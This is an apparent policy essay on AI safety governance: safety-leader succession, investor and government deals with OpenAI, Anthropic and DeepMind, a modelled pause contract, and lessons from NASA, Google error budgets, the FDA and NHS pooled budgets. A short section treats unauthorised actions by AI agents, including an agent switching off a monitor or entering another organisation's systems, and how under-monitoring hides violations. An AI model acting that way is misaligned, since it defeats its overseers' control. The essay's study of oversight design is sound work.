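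The committee should approve the deputy before there is a vacancy. OpenAI avoided a gap in July by naming Jain immediately, and she later defended the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so an interim head needn't be timid. But an interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason to please whoever will make the appointment, and may hesitate to block a training run if that person is the head of research. The committee should therefore choose the permanent head as well, or at least be able to reject the executives' candidate.

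Direct access to the board means the head of safety can speak to the committee without asking her manager. Regular private meetings work better than a right to call one in an emergency, because if she used that right, everyone would see that she had fallen out with the executives. If she already meets the directors every month, she can mention a refused request for compute before it becomes a reason to resign.

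When a safety leader leaves, two independent directors should interview her within a week, with no executives present. They should ask which requests for staff or compute executives refused, which of her findings never reached the board and what she would check first if she were her successor. OpenAI once made departing employees sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. According to Kahn, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. A company should state in writing that no such agreement applies to what a former employee tells the directors, because she may otherwise withhold her concerns from them.

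When a head of safety leaves, her powers should pass to her deputy the same day. Otherwise, no one can use her veto while the post is vacant. If releases require her signature, they will all be held up, and executives will want to appoint the first acceptable candidate. If the deputy is also unavailable, the powers should go to the board's safety committee, not the chief executive.

The same rule should apply when a company abolishes the post or divides it. Suppose a framework requires approval from the head of a single risk team, and the company splits that job among three specialists. Executives could then argue that only the cybersecurity specialist has to approve a model that helps hackers, even if the biology specialist is worried about it. The company should need approval from all three until the board has approved a new rule.

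Routine duties also need an owner. OpenAI committed in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that the text was 17 months old and didn't reflect the company's new structure. OpenAI may have reviewed the document and left it unchanged, and the lack of an update may be unrelated to turnover among its safety leaders. A departing safety head should still give her successor and the committee a dated list of such duties.

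## Agreeing with outside funders who decides

A developer that protects its safety staff from its executives still needs outside money to operate. Investors, suppliers and large customers can influence a release without a seat on the board.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has promised an investor that it will release its model on Monday. The investor may be paying in stages, with the next payment due only if the company meets that date. Giving the safety team three extra weeks could then cost the company the payment. The investor might instead hold a consent right, the power to block certain steps, such as a merger or a new class of shares. Consent rights seldom cover a model's release, but a company that will soon need an investor's consent for another step has a reason to please that investor when it decides whether to delay a release.

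Other terms depend on how well the company does. A convertible loan turns into shares, often at a price set by the next funding round, so a delay that lowers the company's value can give the lender a larger stake. Under repayment terms, the investor takes part of the revenue or profit until it has received an agreed sum.

A supplier of computing power can slow a training run by withholding chips. A company with an exclusive licence can stop the developer from selling through anyone else, and may be able to release the model on its own schedule. A large customer can cancel its contract. A director judging any of these deals should ask who sets the scope of the work, who controls the budget, who can stop the work and who pays if it stops.

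### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, supplied its computing power and sold its models. In 2021 the two companies established procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a paper for the British government's 2023 AI summit, Microsoft said the two had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. Staff documented for the board the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them, and Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of its own product.

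This design makes sense for a funder that also sells the developer's models, because both companies examine the same evidence before either goes ahead. But Microsoft's description of the board includes no rule for disagreements between the companies and no penalty for skipping the review.

Roose (2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India with an unreleased GPT-4 and without the board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first said that the tests had used no OpenAI models, and the NZ Herald printed that denial with the story. After publication, Shaw confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight" that included results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

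Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports of such behaviour and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

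OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The companies should have settled that dispute through their joint board.

The test itself probably did little harm. According to AIChief, former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified that the model posed no significant risk, but that companies need to follow their safety procedures reliably before the technology becomes more powerful. She is right to worry about the precedent. If a company can get approval after a launch, it no longer has to wait for the reviewers, who come under pressure to approve something customers are already using.

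OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The summary also says that Altman didn't tell the directors about the test in India. Windows Central relays a similar account of the India test from the Wall Street Journal, where Hagey is a reporter, so the two accounts may not be independent.

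Mira Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo contains a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's account is evidence that Altman misdescribed the lawyers' advice, but it doesn't show that OpenAI released the model without a review.

A joint board needs some control over the model. The contract could require reviewers from both companies to sign before the developer hands over a new model or switches on access to it. If the partner already has the model, it should have to withdraw any unreviewed version until the review is finished. The board should also send its decisions directly to the directors of both companies, so that no executive has to describe them from memory.

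### Microsoft's repayment terms and licence

Microsoft's 2023 investment gave it a claim on OpenAI's earnings until it had recovered more than it invested. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents about the deal, described OpenAI as in effect "lending the company to Microsoft" until then. That overstates Microsoft's formal power, since OpenAI's directors were able to dismiss their chief executive later that year without asking Microsoft. But an investor waiting for repayment has an interest in the company releasing profitable products.

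Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, including on safety and security, according to Fortune (2024). A funder at such a meeting may learn about a proposed delay before OpenAI's safety committee has decided on it. Developers should tell their safety committee about a possible delay before they tell funders.

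Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud provider and has a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's products still appear first on Microsoft's cloud in most cases, but OpenAI can now sell them through any provider. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

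A capped payment gives a funder less reason to oppose a safety delay than an unlimited share of revenue does. Suppose a new model would bring OpenAI $1 billion a month. A three-month delay would at first cost Microsoft $600 million in payments. But if OpenAI expects to reach the cap before 2030 anyway, Microsoft would still get the same total, a little later.

The new agreement also seems to end the "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. Willison (2026) points out that in February the companies said the clause's definition and procedures were unchanged. In April they made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which he reads as the end of the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also concludes that the clause has ended.

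Removing the clause benefits safety because judgments of a model's capability should depend on tests, and the clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to find that a model had reached AGI and Microsoft a reason to deny it. But the clause also let OpenAI take back control of its most powerful systems, and Microsoft now keeps its licence however capable the models become.

The announced terms do not settle whether Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had blocked. The committee's agreement binds OpenAI, and the India test shows that a partner with access to a model might not wait for approval. A licence should cover only models that the developer has approved for release, and should let the developer suspend access to one that later proves dangerous.

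OpenAI is now less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. Earlier in 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. Microsoft objected but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A developer with several suppliers is less exposed to a threat from any one of them, but has more bills to pay during a pause.

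### SoftBank's deadline

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in the spring of 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, paid in two stages. If OpenAI didn't reorganise its for-profit business by the end of the year, the total could fall to $20 billion.

SoftBank had influence over OpenAI's reorganisation without needing a vote, because half the money depended on the reorganisation going through. The condition didn't mention safety, but the negotiations over the new structure also settled what OpenAI's safety committee could do. Any OpenAI director who wanted another six months to strengthen the committee would have put $20 billion at risk.

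The deadline also let Microsoft, whose agreement OpenAI needed, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware ask for more, because OpenAI had so much to lose by arguing until January. OpenAI gave the attorneys general the promises about the safety committee and completed the reorganisation about two months before the deadline.

A funder can therefore strengthen a safety body by making a payment conditional on its creation. SoftBank made its money conditional only on a corporate form that suited investors. It could also have required a published charter and a staff budget for the committee, at almost no cost to itself.

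### DeepMind's talks with Google

DeepMind, a London research company, tried to secure its independence after selling itself to Google in 2014. Google reportedly agreed to create an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, closer to a nonprofit's, because they didn't think a single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to the new structure.

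By then DeepMind had little to bargain with. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent, Alphabet, waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money and chips, or a promise from Google to keep paying for work it no longer controlled. The founders could have threatened to leave, but Google would have kept the company's research and computers.

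They had much more bargaining power in 2014, when Google wanted to buy the company and they could still refuse to sell. Founders who want a veto over how a buyer uses their technology should put it in the sale agreement. The agreement should also guarantee several years of funding and name someone who can enforce the veto in court.

Promises about scope are also easier for an owner to change. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, was one of two executives who announced this, so the change doesn't show that Google overruled DeepMind. But an independent DeepMind could have kept the pledge for its own models.

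Ownership by a parent company has one advantage for safety. A subsidiary that holds back a model won't run out of money as long as its parent keeps paying, whereas a start-up might. Alphabet can afford a long delay at DeepMind better than most investors could, if its executives will accept one.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Anthropic took large investments from Amazon and Google while limiting their votes. Amazon first invested through convertible notes, a kind of loan, which turned into non-voting shares. Court documents made public in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and could not own more than 15 percent. Google had no votes, board seat or board observer. Britain's competition authority had concluded in 2024 that Google's investment didn't give it material influence over Anthropic.

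Both companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. Despite the limits on their votes, they still have leverage over Anthropic because they supply it with computing power.

Anthropic reduces this dependence by buying from several suppliers. If Amazon threatened to withhold chips, Anthropic could continue some of its work on Google's, and Amazon would lose a very large customer and lower the value of its own shares. In 2023 OpenAI had no comparable alternative to Microsoft.

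| Deal | Who sets the scope | Who holds the budget | Who can stop the work | Who pays if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2026 terms | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, including its safety committee | Mostly OpenAI; Microsoft loses or waits for its share of revenue |
| SoftBank and OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, if it reorganised in time | SoftBank, until each payment | OpenAI | OpenAI |
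| Google and DeepMind | Google | Google | Google, or DeepMind with Google's support | Google, as the owner |
| Amazon and Google at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; a supplier could slow it | Anthropic, which still owes for computing power |

### Defence contracts

A government department that buys access to a model doesn't own part of the developer, and American agencies can usually cancel a contract at any time. Their disputes with developers tend to be about how the agency may use the model.

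In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that developers allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

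Anthropic could easily afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was worth little more than a day's revenue at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a much larger threat, because companies that work for the Pentagon might have had to stop using Anthropic's models too. A director assessing a customer's leverage should therefore consider what else the customer controls, as well as the price of the contract.

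OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted lawful uses but said it would keep control of its safety filters, run the models only in the cloud and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added clearer wording against the surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

Anthropic relied mainly on written limits, while OpenAI relied more on technical control. OpenAI's approach has an advantage because a company that runs the model itself can refuse a request without going to court. But a filter helps only if OpenAI's staff can recognise a forbidden use in classified work and its executives are prepared to be treated as Anthropic was. OpenAI's quick deal also showed Anthropic how easily a customer could find another supplier.

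In both contracts, the Pentagon controlled the budget and negotiated the scope with the developer. Either side could stop, but the developer bore most of the commercial cost. A better contract would let the developer switch off a disputed use while the rest of the service continued, and give an independent reviewer with a security clearance 30 days to decide whether the use was permitted. The Pentagon may reject those terms for military operations. If it does, the developer should decide before signing which requests would make it leave.

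A government can also delay a model without paying for it. In June 2026 Altman told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). This gave officials something close to sign-off on each early customer. OpenAI bore the cost of waiting, so officials could refuse access without losing money from their own budgets.

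### Grants for safety research

A funder of safety research usually agrees the scope when it approves a proposal. The researchers then control the money day to day, but they may avoid findings that would embarrass the people who decide on their next grant. The risk is greatest when a developer funds research on its own models, because it can also withdraw access to them.

A charitable funder can also gain formal authority by giving money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He stayed until 2021, after the payments had ended. A board seat can therefore give a donor more lasting influence than a grant, although OpenAI's later need for billions of dollars made any single donation much less important.

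Developers can fund research without choosing who does it. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund work on keeping AI systems under control, with support from companies including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Because the institute runs the fund, researchers whose results reflect badly on Anthropic don't have to ask Anthropic for their next grant.

The grant agreement should let researchers publish after a short review for dangerous details and guarantee them access to the model until the project ends. It should also cover at least three months' salaries if either side stops the work. Without that money, a researcher who discovers her experiment is unsafe has to choose between continuing it and laying off her assistants.

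### A $100 million contract and a three-month pause

Suppose a partner agrees to pay a developer $100 million to train and release a model for the partner's industry. It will pay $25 million at signing and another $25 million at the end of each of the third, sixth and ninth months, if the developer has finished an agreed stage by then. The work takes a year and costs $8 million a month, or $96 million in all.

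At the end of the third month, just after the second payment, the developer has $26 million. Tests then show that the model helps users with cyberattacks, and the safety committee pauses the work for three months. During the pause, the developer still has to pay $24 million for its staff and rented chips. It is left with $2 million, enough for about a week, and has missed the stage it had to reach to get the next $25 million.

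If the partner never makes that payment and the developer finishes the work with other money, the pause costs the developer $49 million. If another clause also requires it to pay the partner $10 million because the release comes more than a year after signing, the total is $59 million. Executives who know this will press the committee to let the work continue, and its members may hesitate even to ask for more tests.

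The contract could suspend the clock during a safety pause, moving the remaining payment dates back by three months. This would save the $25 million but wouldn't cover the cost of the pause. The developer would run out of cash about a week after restarting and be $22 million short when the third payment arrived.

A reserve solves that problem. The two companies could each put $12 million into a separate account that only the safety committee can draw on. This $24 million has to come on top of the $100 million, because the work needs almost all of that. If the committee never uses the reserve, each company gets its half back.

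A no-penalty clause would cancel the $10 million charge when a safety pause causes the delay. It should also prevent the partner from ending the contract because of the pause, since $50 million is still unpaid at that point and a threat to withhold it could undo the other protections.

To see how these terms change the incentive to pause, suppose releasing an unsafe model would cost the developer $500 million and a three-month pause would fix the fault. An executive who cared only about the company's money would support the pause if the chance of a fault exceeded the cost of pausing divided by $500 million.

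| Contract terms | Cost of the pause to the developer | Chance of a fault above which a pause saves money |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | $59 million | 11.8% |
| Suspended clock | $34 million | 6.8% |
| Suspended clock and shared reserve | $22 million | 4.4% |
| Suspended clock, shared reserve and no penalty | $12 million | 2.4% |

With all three clauses, the executive would accept a pause at about a fifth of the risk he would otherwise require. Even 2.4 percent may be too high for the public, because the $500 million leaves out harm to people the company never has to compensate. The committee should therefore not adopt the executive's threshold.

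The partner will reasonably worry that the developer might label an ordinary delay a safety pause. If the partner paid for the whole reserve, a pause would cost the developer nothing, and a project manager who had fallen behind would be tempted to ask for one. Making the developer pay half discourages this. The contract should also let only the safety committee call a pause and require it to give the partner a written reason within a week, omitting details that would help an attacker.

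The partner may want to limit the pause. But if the developer automatically loses the contract after three months, the committee will face the same pressure in the final week that the clauses were meant to remove. At the end of the third month, the two companies should agree on an extension, or the partner should be free to leave. A partner that leaves would owe no further payments but couldn't reclaim what it had already paid.

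They could avoid some of these problems by tying a payment to the end of the safety review instead of the release. The partner would pay the third $25 million once the committee had seen the full test results and made a decision, even if it decided to hold the model back. The committee might still feel rushed to finish, so the contract should list the test results it must receive before deciding.

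## Learning from shared budgets in other sectors

The reserve in the last example is a shared budget, meaning a pool of money or permitted risk that two or more parties draw on under agreed rules. AI developers have little experience of running one. NASA, Google, the US drug regulator and English councils have more, and a new leader or a hard deadline has already tested some of their rules.

### Paying NASA's engineers from headquarters

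The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers refused because nobody had shown that the shuttle was in danger, which the engineers couldn't do without the pictures.

In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced part of the problem to how NASA paid for safety work. Programmes such as the shuttle bought safety services from offices at NASA's field centres, so a programme with a tight budget could buy less. Safety staff also depended for their jobs on the managers they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors had called for central funding in 1990, but NASA never introduced it.

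The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this group could grant waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly without meeting a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the vehicle and its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A board member told reporters that "independent" meant separate from the programme with the schedule, not from NASA, according to a transcript on SpaceRef.

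Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, called this one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations. In 2004 he appointed a retired admiral, Walter Cantrell, to help set up the authority, SpaceNews reported. NASA's chief engineer gave "warrants" to experts, each responsible for one engineering discipline or one system, such as the orbiter. Headquarters paid for their work from a central pool, and they didn't report to programme managers. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as the programme manager, and headquarters settled any disagreement.

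NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center with funding separate from the programmes. According to NASA (2004), it was soon running its own tests and reviews across the agency. An engineer who doubted a programme's analysis could therefore get a second one without asking the programme to pay for it.

### What changed under a new administrator

Michael Griffin succeeded O'Keefe in 2005. Within about a year he was moving the authority from the warrant holders to NASA's existing engineering departments, where each project would have its own chief engineer. One reasonable argument for this was that engineers who work on a project every day know more about it than an expert elsewhere in the agency. The warrants also hadn't always kept the roles of chief engineer and warrant holder separate. *SOFIA's Engineer Contradicts Claims by Griffin and Cleave* (Cowing, 2006) contains a memo from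 the chief engineer of SOFIA, a telescope mounted in an aircraft, who was also the programme's warrant holder.

Griffin kept the separation between engineering and programme management. In *The Role of Governance*, an article for NASA's staff, he argued that with only one chain of command, either technical perfection or cost and schedule would always take priority. His system divided safety decisions among three parties, so nobody could make them all alone. The technical authority certified that the safety requirements were good enough, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office checked that the manager had complied.

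The funding rule also survived. People with technical authority still had to be paid from outside the programme, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. A safety lead paid by the project can support the process but doesn't hold technical authority, according to a presentation hosted by the National Academies. A developer could adopt nearly the same rule, so that anyone whose salary or compute comes out of a project's budget could advise on the model, but someone else would have to sign off on it.

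A launch decision tested the new arrangement in 2006. Programme managers wanted to fly shuttle mission STS-121, but engineering and safety officials appealed because they feared that more foam would come off the tank. The dispute reached Griffin, who approved the launch. The shuttle returned safely, though one safe flight can't show that he was right to overrule the objectors. He later wrote that the process had worked well, but he was judging his own decision. The process did bring the objection to the person in charge before the launch, which had not happened with Columbia.

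The authority's independence ended when a dispute reached Griffin on appeal, because he was also responsible for finishing the space station and retiring the shuttle by 2010. An AI developer would have the same problem if its chief executive heard the safety team's appeals. It would be better for independent directors to hear them.

### What the shuttle's record can and can't show

NASA lost two of its first 113 shuttle missions, the second being Columbia, and none of the 22 it flew afterward. If the risk hadn't changed, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 flights without a loss. The clean record is therefore weak evidence that the new structure made flights safer.

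The early signs were mixed. Spaceflight Now reported that, before flights resumed in 2005, an outside task group found that NASA had not fully met the three most critical of the recommendations it was checking, including one to stop the tank from shedding foam. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) added that the separate assessments might give too favourable an impression of NASA's overall effort. The first shuttle to fly again lost a large piece of foam during launch, a problem that a technical authority could not fix just by refusing to waive a requirement.

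The board based its recommendation partly on the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy's programme managers don't control technical requirements or the funding for them. The director of its reactor programme serves a term of at least eight years, so a new administration can't easily replace him. A term that long would have been useful at NASA, where a new leader changed the technical authority's design after less than two years.

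The board's other comparison was with the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, but the rockets may also have differed in age and design. Like the study of bank risk officers, this comparison is consistent with the idea that independent reviewers help, but doesn't prove it.

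AI developers differ from NASA in two ways. Congress pays NASA whether or not it launches this month, whereas a developer's headquarters depends on revenue from the models under review. Paying reviewers from the headquarters budget therefore protects them from pressure by project managers, but not from a chief executive who is short of money. NASA also flew the same few vehicles for decades and could list their hazards. An AI technical authority would have to revise its requirements with almost every model. That would take more staff and make the requirements easier to dispute.

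### Error budgets in software

Google's engineers share a budget for how much a service may fail. A team first sets a reliability target, for example that the service should work 99.9 percent of the time. The other 0.1 percent is the error budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of failure over 30 days. If the service fails for longer, the team stops releasing new features until reliability recovers.

The budget settles an old argument between developers, who want to release updates, and reliability engineers, who have to deal with the failures. *Example Error Budget Policy*, a Google template (Thurgood, 2018), attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to updates and other changes. While there is budget left, developers can take some risks without asking for permission each time. Once it runs out, the reliability engineers don't have to persuade anyone that a freeze is necessary. The failures affect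 customers, but exceeding the limit also delays the developers' own work.

A reliability target of 100 percent would remove the risk of argument, but it would also prevent most updates. A Google engineer explains in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* that each further gain in reliability costs much more than the one before and makes less difference to users.

Under Thurgood's policy, if failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. A single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget requires a written investigation, even if plenty of the budget is left. At a 99.9 percent target, a complete outage of just over eight minutes would require one. The investigation must produce at least one top-priority task to address the cause.

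The team must work on reliability if its own bug used up the budget, but it may keep developing features if a company-wide network fault did. Under the policy, the chief technology officer makes the final decision when people disagree about the cause or about whether a particular error should count.

The freeze is harder to enforce when one outage uses the whole month's budget. The rule then stops releases for a month, which Google Cloud (2018) concedes may not be acceptable. It recommends at least slowing releases sharply so that engineers have time to fix the causes. It also suggests waiting until 20 percent of the budget is available again before returning to normal, so that the next small fault does not bring back the freeze. Ordinary errors can also leave little room for accidents. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) works through scenarios for a service that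 uses half its budget on background errors. With a 99.9 percent target, that service has less than 22 minutes a month left for everything else.

The evidence that error budgets improve reliability comes largely from companies that use them. A report from Google includes case studies of Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, and Evernote, which makes a note-taking app. Such accounts are useful for learning how to run an error budget, but companies that adopt one may already care more about reliability than others do. A better argument for error budgets is that both sides agree on the number before they know whose release it will stop.

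### An illustration for AI agents

An error budget could be applied to unauthorised actions by AI agents, though no developer is known to do this. In an invented example, agents inside a company carry out 100,000 tasks in four weeks. The company's target is that 99.95 percent of them involve no unauthorised action, which leaves a budget of 50 tasks. Only minor, contained violations count towards it, such as an agent opening a file it didn't need in a test environment.

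When the budget runs out, agents get no new permissions, and nobody replaces the model with a more capable one. Staff may still work on containment and install security fixes. If one cause accounts for more than ten violations, someone outside the project investigates it.

Violations are harder to count than website outages. Users complain when a website goes down, but an unauthorised action may go unnoticed, and a team could improve its figures by monitoring less. The company should therefore plant some violations each month and measure how many the monitors find. If they detect 60 percent of the planted violations and report 30 real ones, the best estimate is 50 real violations, which is enough to use up the budget.

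The chief technology officer would be a poor judge of disputes if he is also responsible for delivering the agents. The head of safety should decide what counts. The project's managers should be able to appeal to the board's safety committee, but the restrictions should stay in force during the appeal.

Serious violations need a different rule. If an agent switches off a monitor or gets into another organisation's systems, the work should stop at once, however much of the budget remains. Otherwise a manager could argue that the company had planned for 50 violations and that this was only the twelfth.

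Catastrophic harm can't have an error budget. A budget limits harm by stopping work after some harm has already happened, which makes sense for a website that was down for 40 minutes. If the first failure could kill thousands of people, the budget would stop work too late. The people at risk also haven't agreed to any amount of harm.

Such a small risk is also very hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 100,000 per task, a company would need about 300,000 tasks without a catastrophe. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like those it had tested. A new model or a determined attacker would make much of that evidence irrelevant.

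Minor failures can be early signs of a major one, but a budget may encourage people to get used to the minor ones. Over 22 years NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem because the shuttles kept returning. A team that stays within its budget every month could make the same mistake. For each minor violation, someone should therefore ask what would have happened if the agent had been more capable or had wider access.

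### Fees and deadlines at the US drug regulator

Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their products. Congress introduced the fees in 1992 because reviews were slow and the agency needed more staff. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines. After Congress revised the law in 1997, the agency had ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

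The FDA can still refuse to approve a drug, and a company that disagrees can appeal to more senior officials at the agency. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that by 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within its time limits, but no law required it to meet them. The pressure comes indirectly, through Congress, which has to renew the fees every five years. An agency that often missed its deadlines would have a harder time defending its budget.

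Faster reviews help patients who are waiting for a treatment. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The law's critics worried that the FDA was becoming too dependent on the companies it regulated, but for years nobody properly studied the effect on safety.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the approval times of new drugs since 1950 in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that after 1992, approvals bunched up in the two months before a review deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew one of those drugs for safety reasons were 5.5 times the odds for drugs approved at other times, and the odds that one later received the FDA's most serious warning were 4.4 times as high.

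If 2 percent of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of those approved just before the deadline were too. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, which in this example would mean a withdrawal rate anywhere from just under 3 percent to 36 percent.

Drugs approved just before the FDA's deadline were far more likely to need later regulatory action than those approved in the months after it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). Some of these problems could arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and are more likely to cause harm, but that should also affect drugs approved after the deadline. Rushed decisions are therefore a more convincing explanation, although reviewers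 may also have kept the most worrying applications for longer and examined them more closely.

The FDA disputed the findings. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, said "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready". Carpenter and his co-authors rechecked their data and stood by their conclusions.

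There were so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result, so neither side's figures are conclusive. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later counted severe warnings and safety alerts as well as withdrawals, and again found higher rates among drugs approved just before a deadline. On balance, the evidence suggests that the deadlines made some decisions worse, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much worse.

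The fees themselves may have helped by paying for more reviewers. Psychiatric Times quotes the 2008 authors as arguing that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" could keep reviews just as quick without the added risk. An AI project could follow that advice by paying for enough testers to finish in four weeks but allowing them six. It should also record when approvals happen. If most come in the last two days before the deadline, the reviewers probably need more staff or more time.

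An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator has more influence over it than a drug company has over the FDA, because the developer can often replace an evaluator it finds too strict. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new medicine in the United States and can't choose a different regulator, and no single company's fees keep the agency running. Several developers could reduce their influence over evaluators by paying fixed annual fees into one fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators, but they might still jointly push for shorter reviews.

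### Pooled health and care budgets in England

An older patient who is ready to leave hospital may have to stay because nobody has arranged care at home. In England the National Health Service (NHS) pays for the hospital bed, and the local council is responsible for much of the care at home. If the council spends more on care, the NHS may get most of the savings. A pooled budget lets the two contribute to one fund and spend it on whichever service the patient needs.

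Section 75 of the NHS Act 2006 is the best-known legal basis for pooled funds. A second set of provisions followed in 2022, according to the Department of Health and Social Care (2024). The Better Care Fund, a national scheme, requires NHS boards and councils to pool some money and agree on a plan for spending it, according to the guide to NHS finance from HFMA, the professional body for NHS finance staff. The pooled share can still be small. *(Shared) Funding*, from the European long-term care research project INTERLINKS, gives an older estimate of about 3.4 percent of health and social care spending.

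One partner must host the fund and is responsible for its accounts and audit. In its advice on setting up a fund, Medway Council says the host should appoint a manager and arrange quarterly reports on income, spending, performance and risks. The manager runs the fund within the agreed plan, so neither partner can simply move the money to something else. Disagreements usually go to the partners' senior managers and then to mediation. Neither partner has a safety veto, though both keep their legal duties to patients and residents.

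The partners also agree on what to do if the fund runs out. Suppose the NHS contributes £60 million and the council £40 million, and home care run by the council costs £5 million more than planned. If they share overspends in proportion to their contributions, the NHS pays £3 million and the council £2 million. The council then has less reason to control the cost than if it had to pay the full £5 million. But if it has to pay the full amount, it may refuse to run expensive services that mainly save the NHS money. A common compromise is to share costs that neither partner could have prevented and charge each partner for its own mistakes.

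The City of London Corporation's *Draft S75 agreement* (2019) has separate clauses for contributions, the management of the fund, and overspends. It also distinguishes pooled funds from "aligned" funds, which the partners plan together but keep in their own accounts. Brent Council's *Risk Share and Overspends*, a schedule for 2026–27, has rules for sharing overspends and underspends but also includes the sentence "There are no pooled funds requiring financial management." Because such rules can exist without a pooled fund, someone judging a joint AI project should check that the money for safety is in a common account.

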